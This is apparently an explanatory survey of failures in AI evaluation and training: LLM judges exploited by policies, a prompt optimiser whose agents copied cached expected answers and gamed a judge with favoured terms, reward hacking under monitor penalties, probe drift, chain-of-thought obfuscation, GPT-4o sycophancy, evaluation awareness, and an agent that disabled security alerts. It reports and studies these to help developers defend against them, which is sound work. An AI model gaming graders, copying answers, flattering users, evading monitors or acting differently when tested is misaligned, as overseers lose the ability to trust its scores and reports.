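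During training, the rejected share of new credits on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. In repeat weak-judge runs with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rejected share rose by about as much, so the pattern isn't limited to very small models.

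Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion, when it implied something without stating it, or when it was only on the right topic. At the refund shop, an email that gave the amount but no date might pass a criterion that required both. Splitting that criterion in two should help, and code could check for the date. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) similarly uses fixed checks where possible and shows the judge only the material needed for the remaining criteria.

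Judges that reason before they answer may also resist exploitation for longer, but the evidence is mixed. Wang describes a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues in which policies easily exploited judges that didn't reason. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with a stronger gold judge, but partly by producing adversarial answers that exploited weaknesses in both judges.

The experiments support choosing a strong judge and testing it on the answers the policy produces. They are much weaker evidence for any estimate of how long a judge will stay reliable. In two of the three controlled studies, the researchers planted either the bias or the behaviour that exploited it, and all three used policies with at most 4 billion parameters. A much larger policy might write convincing wrong answers more often, or it might find enough correct answers that it has less to gain from wrong ones.

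A better judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy with the strong judge, the frontier models still preferred it to the original model when they applied the rubric, but preferred the original when they compared answers without one. The trained policy's answers were more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less concise, less relevant and less often factually correct. The newer judges' tendency to penalize padding could partly explain the preference for the original, but not the factual errors. The strong judge had mostly applied the rubric as written, and the rubric dealt more with what an answer should include than with whether it was correct.

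## A production system that optimised prompts against a judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes how judges and other evaluators failed in a working system where no researcher had planted a flaw. Vansh Wahi, an AI engineer, spent several months running software that rewrote prompts for commercial contract analysis, legal compliance review and code-quality assessment.

### Two loops

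The first loop improves the prompt of an agent that reviews documents. Software runs the agent on a suite of test cases. One model diagnoses the failures, another drafts a change to the prompt, and a third, the *Teacher*, approves or rejects the draft. The software applies each approved change, reruns the suite, and keeps the new prompt if the pass rate has not fallen.

In seven compliance suites, human reviewers recorded whether a contract clause broke policy, which words were at fault, and why. The agent gets one score for its yes-or-no answer and another for how closely the words it quotes match the reviewer's. An LLM judge gives a third score for whether the agent's explanation means the same as the reviewer's. In two other contract suites, an LLM judge decides whether the agent's free-form work satisfies a written statement.

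The second loop improves a judge that rates code from 1 to 5. Software compares the judge's ratings with reference scores, and a model rewrites the judge's prompt to reduce the *mean absolute error*, the average distance between the two.

### A default score and an inverted label

In an early version of the second loop, the rewriting model replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose that lacked the ratings the parser needed, so the parser silently entered a 3 for every quality. Because this lowered the mean error from 0.96 to 0.92, the loop selected the placeholder prompt, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

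A constant rating of 3 does well because it is never more than 2 points off on this scale. Suppose three pieces of code deserve 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge gives them 4, 4 and 5. The judge's mean error is 1.33. Giving all three a 3 halves the error to 0.67, although the ratings no longer distinguish good code from bad. Checking whether better code got higher ratings, or counting how often the parser used its default, would have exposed the problem.

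Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, measured how much such defaults affect published benchmarks of multiple-choice questions about images. They kept the models' stored answers fixed and changed only what the scorer did when it couldn't find a chosen option. On MMAD, a benchmark about defects in industrial products, one rule matched any unreadable answer to the option with the most similar spelling. It counted the reply "The object is a nail" as "Yes", which happened to be correct. Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% under that rule and 44.4% when unreadable answers counted as wrong. Three models that always gave a letter scored the same either way, so a developer who tested only those models would not have noticed the default.

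Unnoticed settings can also corrupt an evaluation before scoring starts. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) almost reported results for the wrong condition because a missing setting had turned off a model's written reasoning. A fresh baseline run on the same day revealed the error. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), a length limit cut some test answers to a few words and produced a spurious 32-point effect. Neither evaluation was being used to optimise a system, so the errors distorted measurements without making a system worse.

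Wahi's first loop produced a worse system. A program converted the reviewers' feedback into labels by looking for a particular piece of text in each record. When the text was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. This error mislabelled an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm. The loop then treated the correct answer as a fault and deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

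In a single evaluation, the wrong label would have lowered the agent's score by one point. In the optimisation loop, it led to the deletion of the prompt's rules for finding a real defect. Held-out cases might not have revealed this, because the same program could have mislabelled them too. Deleting the rules would then have raised the scores on both the optimisation cases and the held-out cases.

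### Preferred words and cached answers

The optimiser also exploited a weakness in the judge of explanations, which gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. It changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at identifying defects.

The size of this jump is less certain than the two percentages suggest. The compliance suites have between 9 and 19 cases, and no single suite size in that range can produce both percentages, so they probably come from different sets of cases, such as 3 of 13 and 12 of 15. *PrefPO* (2026), a study of automatic prompt optimisation, provides some independent support for the mechanism. It also found prompts that gamed the evaluation criteria, for example by restricting vocabulary too much, and lowered quality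 in ways the target metric didn't capture.

The largest false scores came from agents that could read files. In early runs, Wahi's agents worked in folders that still held the results of previous evaluations, including the expected answers. Some agents listed the folder, opened the results and copied the answer for the current case. They passed all 47 cases in one contract suite. With the old files and the file tools removed, the same agent set-up passed 32 (68.1%). Across six suites, the runs with access to the answers all scored 100%, while those without access scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

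A mistake in the 47-case suite revealed the copying. The expected answer to one case was that a full stop in a standard preamble was a fatal policy violation. No honest review would reach that conclusion, so an agent that passed the case had almost certainly seen the answer.

### Six versions of the code judge

Wahi also tried to fix the code judge, which was too lenient. It had given 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that never released memory and would eventually crash, while a human expert gave it 1. These are the results of six versions of its prompt on 54 code directories, with counts calculated from the reported percentages:

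| Round | Change | Exact matches with reference | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a similar leak in user interfaces | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

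The four changes to the rubric's content did not improve exact agreement. The sixth version kept the rubric's wording and only made the judge write its rationale before its score. A language model writes its output in order, so a score written first can't depend on the rationale that follows, and that rationale may merely justify the score the model has already chosen.

The new order gained five directories over round 5, but only three over the original prompt. Even if it corrected five ratings and introduced no new errors, a standard paired test would give a p-value of about 0.06. The drop in mean error makes a real improvement more likely, and other research partly supports it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the rationale generally made judges worse on an easier set of comparisons. On a harder set, weaker judges often got much worse, but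 a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly. Putting the rationale first is easy and probably worth doing, but a developer shouldn't expect a nine-point gain from it.

The reference scores add further doubt. Senior engineers scored 15 directories, and a model that Wahi had tuned to match them scored the other 39, so for most of the table a better match means closer agreement with that model. The model came within 0.3 points of the engineers on average, but this was measured on the same directories used to tune it.

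This also complicates one of Wahi's examples of overfitting. The judge's prompt was tuned on 15 directories. The judge matched the human scores on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If those 15 are the ones the engineers scored, the judge matched 12 of them and only 16 of the other 39. Overfitting and poorer labels may each explain part of that gap.

### Containing the optimiser

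Wahi's remedy is an architecture called PROCTOR, in which no component can both propose a change and apply it. A coordinating agent runs the tests and edits the files. The models that diagnose failures, draft changes and grade drafts only receive and return text, with no access to files. They start afresh in each iteration, although the drafting model retains the objections while it revises a rejected draft. The agent under test runs in a clean workspace so that it cannot find cached answers.

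Before the Teacher reads a draft, code applies four checks:

- The draft adds no more than one example.
- It makes no more than two edits to the instructions, or five if the diagnosing model has called for restructuring.
- It doesn't tell the agent to read files, search, run commands or call outside services.
- The resulting prompt can still be parsed and asks for the same output format.

The Teacher can't overrule a failed check. These checks take almost no compute, whereas running the suite takes a lot. In one run with 100 cases, diagnosing, drafting and grading used about 15,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), and the evaluation used about 45 million.

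The Teacher remains because some questions depend on meaning. Suppose a draft limits contracts to a 12-month term. The rule is sound if it comes from the company's policy, but it is overfitting if the optimiser inferred it from three failed cases that happened to have longer terms. The wording could be identical in both cases, so a pattern match can't distinguish between them.

PROCTOR also holds out some cases at the start of a run and never gives them to the models that write and grade changes. The coordinator extracts only the overall pass rate on these cases. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could move the result by one case, though Wahi considers these results good evidence that the improvement generalised. The seven compliance suites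 were too small to have held-out cases.

The last safeguard is a deliberate version of the impossible full-stop case. Wahi calls it a *canary*, after the fake credentials that security teams plant to catch intruders who use them. An honest agent should fail the canary, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. The method can expose copied answers even if nobody knows how the agent got them, but not a preamble full of favoured words. An agent that cheated selectively could also fail the canary and escape notice.

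Canaries also need to be kept away from the optimiser. The mislabelled tax case was much like an accidental canary, since a correct review would fail it, and the optimiser made the agent worse to pass it. A follow-up paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), recommends reporting canaries separately from the quality score for a similar reason. It also treats a canary pass as an alarm, not as proof of cheating, because a coincidence or an unrelated bug could cause it.

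### Thirteen rejections

Over roughly fifty iterations, Wahi recorded 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The draft told the agent to use files or commands | 3 |
| The draft added too many examples | 2 |
| The draft replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| An agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

The list doesn't fully support Wahi's view that the gates prevented a bad promotion in each case. The placeholder incident appears to be the one in which the loop promoted the prompt and a person found the mistake. The two drafts with too many examples broke the check's limit of one, but the drafting model's instructions allowed three. The clearest successes for the checks that run before the Teacher are therefore the blocking of the three drafts about files and commands.

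The six falls in pass rate are good evidence against relying on the Teacher, which had approved all six changes, including one that cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the suite caught the falls. But nobody counted the harmful changes that passed every gate, and nobody ran the system without the gates for comparison. The 13 rejections therefore don't show how much protection the design gives.

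Wahi lists several unresolved failures. One judge failed an agent for reporting an unlawful 36-month term instead of a stray semicolon in the same clause. Another rejected a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. The Teacher is also an LLM judge, and a drafting model with three attempts can learn what the Teacher accepts without improving the prompt.

All this evidence comes from one author, one family of models and internal systems that outsiders can't inspect. Most suites have fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate comes from a single run. Small suites also make it easier for a loop to keep a prompt that scored well by luck, a bias that *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) acknowledges in its own selection from 24 validation tasks. Each incident still shows that a failure can happen, but the incidents are weak evidence of how often it does.

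### Should fixed checks outrank the judge?

Wahi mainly recommends treating the judge's scores as advisory and letting fixed checks overrule them, because persuasive text can't change a fixed check's result. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) describes a case where this would have helped. Several trained versions of a model wrote many answers that a simple syntax check showed weren't valid Python, yet their scores from LLM judges stayed high.

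However, deterministic code caused at least four of the eleven kinds of failure in Wahi's report. Two were the parser's default score and the program that inverted labels, both described above. In a third, a scoring script crashed when correct answers arrived as a list. In a fourth, a script required the agent's quotation to overlap with the reviewer's by at least 50%, measured as the number of words they shared divided by the number of words in either. If the reviewer marked a 40-word provision and the agent quoted only the 18 words that mattered, the overlap was 45% and the agent failed.

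The parser and the labelling program did the most damage because they filled in missing information. The parser turned a missing rating into a 3, and the labelling program turned a missing piece of text into "compliant". If the parser had stopped the run instead, the empty prompt could not have won. The crash and the overlap rule only rejected good work, and a check that can only reject can't promote a broken prompt by itself. Rejecting good work still does harm, and an optimiser may respond by making the agent quote useless boilerplate.

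Hasan and Lwowski provide evidence both for this distinction and for its limits. On MathVision, a benchmark of maths problems with images, more than half of each model's answers were unreadable to the scorer. The scorer's fallback was to mark these answers wrong, so it gave no undeserved credit. But on MMAD, the same strict approach rejected correct answers that models had given in words instead of letters. None of the standard scoring rules reliably recovered what the models had answered. An LLM judge that didn't see the correct answers agreed with human readers on 127 of 130 responses. A fixed check should therefore not override a judge on what a text means.

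PROCTOR doesn't fully remove the judge's influence either. It makes the final decision to keep a prompt through a fixed comparison of two pass rates, but in the free-form suites, an LLM judge decides which cases pass. The preamble of favoured words could satisfy all four fixed checks and raise a pass rate that depends on the judge. The fixed checks can block a change, but passing them doesn't show that the change made the agent better at its job.

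The right amount of authority for a reviewer may also depend on the model. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) tested a gate that limited when an LLM reviewer could change an agent's proposal. With Qwen as the model, the reviewer corrected 2 wrong answers and spoiled 7 right ones without the gate, and corrected 1 and spoiled none with it. With Mistral, the reviewer corrected 6 and spoiled 4 without the gate, and corrected none and spoiled none with it.

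A developer also has to decide what happens when the judge gives no usable verdict. According to LiteLLM's *llm as a judge* documentation, its guardrail logs a warning and lets the response through. This keeps a chatbot available when its judge fails and may be reasonable if a bad answer does little harm. However, an optimiser could learn to exploit it.

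## Monitors, user feedback and recognised tests

If a monitor's warnings are only logged, they can't stop a bad answer, but a model in training can't optimise against them either. A monitor's flags, users' ratings and a model's conduct in a safety test can all be informative as long as nobody treats them as targets. Developers are tempted to do so because each looks like an easy way to measure good behaviour.

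### What to do with a flag

When a monitor flags an answer during training, the developer can *investigate* the cause. They can also *discard* the answer, so that the model learns nothing from it, or *penalise* it by reducing its reward.

In a December 2026 post on measuring alignment, OpenAI says it tracks flags during a training run, investigates how training contributes to the flagged behaviour, and decides whether to continue, modify or pause the run. The post also describes an agent in internal use that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, because it thought the instruction covered monitoring notifications. Reading the case reveals both the misunderstanding and the fact that the agent had enough access to turn off the alerts. A penalty would have discouraged the action without revealing either.

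The three uses put different pressure on the model. Suppose a coding agent in GRPO training writes eight answers to one problem. One answer is correct, five are wrong, and two are hacks that make the tests pass. The monitor flags one hack and misses the other. A pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and a hack that the developer penalises earns −1. These are the resulting advantages:

| Use of the flag | Correct answer | Missed hack | Flagged hack | Wrong answer |
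|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate only | +1.21 | +1.21 | +1.21 | −0.72 |
| Discard | +1.46 | +1.46 | none | −0.59 |
| Penalise | +1.37 | +1.37 | −1.76 | −0.20 |

Training always reinforces a missed hack as strongly as a correct answer. If flagged hacks are investigated but not penalised, training also reinforces them until somebody repairs the tests. Penalising them fixes that, but training then discourages one hack and reinforces another when the only relevant difference is that the monitor flagged the first. If the monitor misses very few hacks, the model will mostly learn to stop hacking, but if it misses a recognisable kind of hack, the model may learn to produce that kind.

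### Penalties on written reasoning

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI drew attention to this problem in March 2025, in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*. They used a language model to monitor another model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. They found that penalising flagged reasoning can remove signs of reward hacking from the chain of thought without stopping the hacking. This leaves the developer worse off, because the reasoning no longer gives any warning.

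A developer can avoid this direct pressure by hiding the reasoning from the graders that assign rewards, as OpenAI did in September 2026. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning and alert people. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term *monitorability* for how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. OpenAI measures monitorability during training and before deployment.

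A grader that sees only the finished work, and not the reasoning, gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation. It also rewards cheating that leaves no trace in the result, even if the model plainly stated its plan in its reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not fully protect it either, since a 2026 paper by Drori and colleagues found that training on outputs alone can also make reasoning less revealing. A plausible explanation is that the same model writes both, so habits it learns for outputs can carry over to its reasoning.

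### Training against a monitor

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared several ways of using a monitor during training. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in three environments, each with a loophole:

- In the *coding* environment, the model solves programming problems, and it can replace the function that runs the tests with its own.
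- In *medical chat*, patients suggest a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The model gets full reward for agreeing with a physician's answer and half reward for agreeing with a wrong suggestion.
- In *biography generation*, the model earns reward for the number of facts, the share that are true, and the quality of the writing. It can score higher overall by adding invented facts.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant worthless answers before their policy exploited a judge. Here the hacking emerged without that preparation, so the results are more relevant to ordinary training.

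Wong and colleagues used two monitors, an LLM judge and a *probe*. The judge, Qwen3 235B, was given a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. The probe was a small classifier that reads the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. They set both monitors to flag about 5% of honest answers by mistake. The model wrote no reasoning before it answered, so this study doesn't test penalties on reasoning.

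Each experiment had ten runs, with the training data in a different order each time. In the coding environment, every run without a monitor ended in reward hacking. With a simple penalty for flagged answers, most runs still ended that way. The model trained with the judge's penalty solved slightly more problems than it had before training, but far fewer than a model trained without the loophole. The model trained with the probe's penalty solved slightly fewer than before training.

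#### Accuracy before and during training

The monitors were fairly accurate before training, so Wong and colleagues built artificial ones to find out how much accuracy mattered. They randomly flipped some of the true labels to produce monitors that were 90%, 70% or 50% accurate and whose mistakes had no pattern to learn. The 90% and 70% versions matched or outperformed real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training.

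A monitor that is right 90% of the time can be enough because honest attempts then earn more on average than hacks. A hack earned 3.5 points and the penalty was 3, so if the monitor catches nine hacks in ten, a hack earns 0.8 points on average. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time and averaged 1.55 points, which falls to 1.25 if one attempt in ten is wrongly penalised.

By the same arithmetic, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts has to catch at least 70% of hacks for honesty to be rewarded more than hacking. A monitor that starts above that level can fall below it as the model changes. Wong and colleagues checked three runs and found that the Qwen judge's accuracy fell by 43%.

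Three other judges, from different developers, lost between 30% and 34% on the same answers, although the model had never trained against them. These estimates are very uncertain (the 95% interval for GLM 5.1 runs from 12% to 48%), and stronger judges or better prompts might have lost less. Still, a developer who trains against one judge and checks the result with another can't assume that the second judge is independent of the first.

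Testing the four judges before training would not have identified the best one, because they all did about equally well on a fixed set of answers. During training, more capable judges tended to lose less accuracy. The model trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for the one trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before giving its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse, which adds to the mixed evidence on reasoning judges.

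#### A probe that stops working quietly

Training can also change a model's activations so that a probe's scores become unreliable. To measure this, Wong and colleagues gave the same answers to the trained model and the original one and compared the probe's scores. A difference means that training has altered the activations the probe reads. They found a difference in every run that used a probe as a penalty, though it appeared after hacking had become common. They worry about this more than about an ordinary miss because other tools that read activations could fail at the same time, and the answers would show no sign of it.

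They then trained a better probe on hacks from three earlier runs. When they repeated those three runs with the new probe as a penalty, they found no hacking or drift. In seven runs that used the data in a new order, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the activations drifted about as far as they had with the ordinary probe. Someone who only counted hacks would have missed this difference. Matching a probe to each run would probably be too expensive for a large developer, because the developer would first have to let the same run go wrong.

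#### How hard to push

Mild or infrequent penalties failed because hacking was still worth it. Stronger penalties suppressed hacking more often, but made the monitor account for a larger share of the total reward. For probes, a larger share was weakly correlated with more drift (0.24 in absolute value). In the harshest version, the penalty grew with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution. In 40% of those runs, the model ended up giving only incorrect answers.

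Discarding flagged answers instead of penalising them eliminated the drift in the probe runs. This is consistent with the drift being caused by the contrast between flagged and missed hacks, since discarding removes that contrast. But the model still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start, and discarding did not help with LLM judges.

Easier problems also reduced hacking. With no monitor, 100% of runs on the standard set of problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% on an easier set, where hacking also started about 70 steps later. This fits the earlier calculation, in which an empty refund answer gained less when more answers passed. Continuing the easy runs for twice as long made little difference, so the easier problems probably did more than delay the hacking.

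Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to the other two environments. They lowered the monitors' thresholds, used easier problems, chose a stronger judge, and discarded flagged answers when the monitor was a probe. These are the changes in reward hacking compared with no monitor:

| Environment | Monitor | Simple penalty | With the design changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
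| Medical chat | LLM judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies | LLM judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

In medical chat, both monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe lowered performance by 1.2 points, while the judge didn't lower it at all. In the biographies, the judge fully suppressed invented facts, but the probe mostly failed. It caught 68% of the hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the run. Easier problems and discarding made the probe's results slightly worse, so the advice to use them doesn't apply to every environment.

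The study involved one small model and loopholes that the researchers had defined in advance. A developer facing an unknown loophole would find it harder to choose a threshold or to notice that a monitor was failing. Wong and colleagues say that no intervention fully removed reward hacking without reducing performance. The judge in medical chat looks like an exception, but the statement is fair for the three environments taken together. The researchers also say that monitoring can't replace careful design of the environment. In the coding environment, for example, someone who investigated a single flagged answer could have protected the test function, so that later answers could not earn reward by replacing it.

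### Approval ratings and the GPT-4o update

Users' ratings, like a monitor's flags, are useful for finding mistakes. If customers of the refund shop give many conversations a thumbs-down, the owner can read them and may find that the agent has misunderstood the returns policy. But suppose 80 of 100 customers are owed a refund, and customers approve of the agent if it pays them and disapprove if it doesn't. An agent that decides every case correctly gets 80% approval, while one that pays everyone gets 100% despite giving 20 refunds the shop didn't owe.

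OpenAI encountered a version of this problem on April 25, 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

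The GPT-4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), also said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

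The evidence before release had mostly looked good. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts, showed no obvious problems. The small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions in live use, seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

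The A/B test was weak evidence because it measured roughly what the new reward had trained the model to produce. A model that has learned to win approval should do well in a live comparison based on approval, whether or not its answers have improved. The auditor who only re-reads the refund shop's three fields has the same problem. The testers' unease was vague, but it didn't depend on the users' ratings. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, compared OpenAI's account to a good post-mortem of a service outage. In an outage, though, the usual measurements would have shown that something was broken.

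A vague concern from expert testers is a good reason to delay a release long enough to write a specific test. For instance, a developer could ask the model the same question on behalf of users with opposite opinions and check whether the answer changes to match each user's opinion. Testers' impressions should not simply overrule other test results, because experts probably find something slightly odd about many updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI's account covers only a case where they were right.

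OpenAI promised to include sycophancy in its release tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) summarises this as testing a model's personality problems like any other safety risk. OpenAI also said it would refine its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and add guardrails for honesty. These changes seem sensible, but a sycophancy test can also become a target, and a model tuned to pass it may still be sycophantic in situations the test doesn't cover.

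### When a model recognises a test

A safety test gives a model an opportunity to misbehave and records what it does. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*, and behave well only for that reason. In 2025, OpenAI trained o3 to reason about rules against scheming, and covert rule-breaking in its tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI warned that the model's increased ability to recognise tests might be affecting the results, so the true improvement could be smaller.

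Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models detect tests, points out that a model may behave badly because it has detected that its actions in a simulation will have no consequences. A chess player might likewise practise with a reckless opening that she would never risk in a tournament.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines a broader habit called *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or overseen when that goes beyond the scenario itself. A model can do this in training, in a test or in ordinary use. According to OpenAI, where Nitishinskaya works, metagaming increased during parts of the training meant to improve the capabilities of o3 and later models, and the increase appeared in games and capability tests as well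 as safety tests. One likely reason is that working out what a grader will score highly helps a model earn reward, even if nobody intended to teach it that.

Metagaming is far more common in tests than in normal use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found it in 62 to 76% of samples from alignment tests but only 0.12% of production traffic. In simulated deployments, rates of evaluation awareness were within 2.6 times the production rates. OpenAI builds these simulations by having a new model continue real conversations with identifying details removed. For agents, another language model imitates the tools' responses, and inconsistencies in those responses can still reveal that the setting is artificial.

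### Respecting warnings in tests and in use

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that models' test scores looked worse than their behaviour in production. If models simply behaved better when they recognised a test, the scores should have looked better. The study covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. It compared six models' decisions on a test called "Respecting Warnings" with similar decisions from real use, taken from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

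All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in production. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models also wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5% of production cases. The production figures are much higher than 0.12%, probably because Hsu and Arnesen selected situations that resemble a test, and because suspecting a test isn't the same as metagaming.

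What mattered was apparently what a model inferred about the purpose of the test:

| Purpose the model inferred | Respected the warning |
|---|---|
| Respecting warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Resisting prompt injection (wrong) | 22.8% |
| All test attempts | 46.1% |

These two purposes call for nearly opposite behaviour. Suppose the refund agent opens an order and finds the note "Do not pay: fraud check in progress". If the note is a real warning, the agent should stop. If an attacker planted it, the agent should ignore it and continue with its task. An agent that concludes it is being tested for prompt injection may ignore a warning that it would have obeyed in real use.

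The figures in the table don't prove that the inference caused the behaviour, because models may have guessed wrong more often on tasks that were harder for other reasons. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment in which they told agents different things about the same test. Telling them only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose substantially raised the success rate, and telling them a wrong one substantially lowered it.

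This is good evidence that a model's view of the purpose can change what it does. It is weaker evidence about how much of the gap that view explains, because telling an agent that a test is about respecting warnings is close to telling it to respect them. The test's warnings may also be subtler than those in the production cases, because evaluators design such tests to provoke known failures. Hsu and Arnesen say they matched the two settings only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample. Their figures also depend on what the models wrote down, and AISI found that models often omit their reasons even when they cheat.

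Another OpenAI experiment supports the same conclusion. Researchers trained a model on invented documents about tasks that it could complete only by secretly breaking a rule. One version of the documents indicated that the grader rewards completion at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. The model's honesty in later tests depended on what it had learned about the grader. In one test, researchers asked it to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, then gave it a task that required the tool.

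There is also evidence that models act more safely when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, compared hazardous tasks where a model's reasoning suggested it suspected a test with hazardous tasks where it didn't. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the tasks where it seemed suspicious and 39% of the others, and two other open-weight models differed in the same direction. Suspecting a test may have made the models more careful. But an obviously dangerous task could also make a model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

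One episode from *SayDo* shows that a model's awareness of being tested is, on its own, a poor guide to how it will behave. The model recognised that it was in a simulated evaluation and considered that refusing might be correct. It then reasoned that the operator's instruction was explicit and that the evaluation probably required it to finish pouring a liquid, so it poured. It acted unsafely because it was trying to pass the test and guessed wrong about what the test rewarded.

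A test with such a gap can still be useful for comparing models. OpenAI says that models that scored better on the warnings test also tended to respect warnings more often in production. But the ranking isn't guaranteed to hold. If one model scored 50% with the smallest reported gap and another scored 40% with the largest, their production rates would be about 60% and 77%, so the model with the lower test score would be safer.

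Comparing successive versions of the same model is riskier. Suppose the model makes one of the two guesses in the table on every attempt, and the success rate for each guess stays fixed. An old version that guesses the right purpose 40% of the time will score about 38%. A new version that guesses right 80% of the time will score about 54%, even if it responds to warnings in production exactly as the old one did. Further training could make the model score higher in this way by making it better at working out what graders want. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between the test and production directly, which would help reveal such a change as long as the production cases stay comparable as users and tasks change.

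## Checking whether a score still measures what was meant

Developers can check whether a score still tracks the intended behaviour by comparing test results with what happens in production, as OpenAI has begun to do. They can also compare the score with a human investigation, a transcript or a hidden test, or search for failures. Some of these methods take far more resources than others, and all of them miss something.

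### Auditing a random sample of passes

The most direct method is to have a person investigate cases that passed. Suppose the refund shop picks 300 of last month's approved refunds at random, and an auditor contacts the courier and the customer about each one. If she finds 12 that the shop didn't owe, the estimated rate of false passes is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3% to 6.9%.

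If she finds no bad refunds among the 300, the true rate may still be above zero. If 1% of refunds were bad, the chance of drawing 300 good ones in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. If it makes 10,000 refunds a month, up to about 100 of them could still be bad.

This assumes that the auditor recognises every false pass. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculated how many agent transcripts a reviewer must read, without finding a violation, to rule out a violation rate of 5% or more. A perfect reviewer would need to read 59, a person who catches 80% of violations about 75, and an automated reviewer that catches half about 120. If the shop's auditor likewise catches only half of the false passes, a clean sample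 of 300 rules out rates above 2%, not 1%.

An audit of approved refunds also won't include the customer whose kettle refund the guardrail wrongly blocked. To find such errors, the auditor needs a second sample, taken from the refusals.

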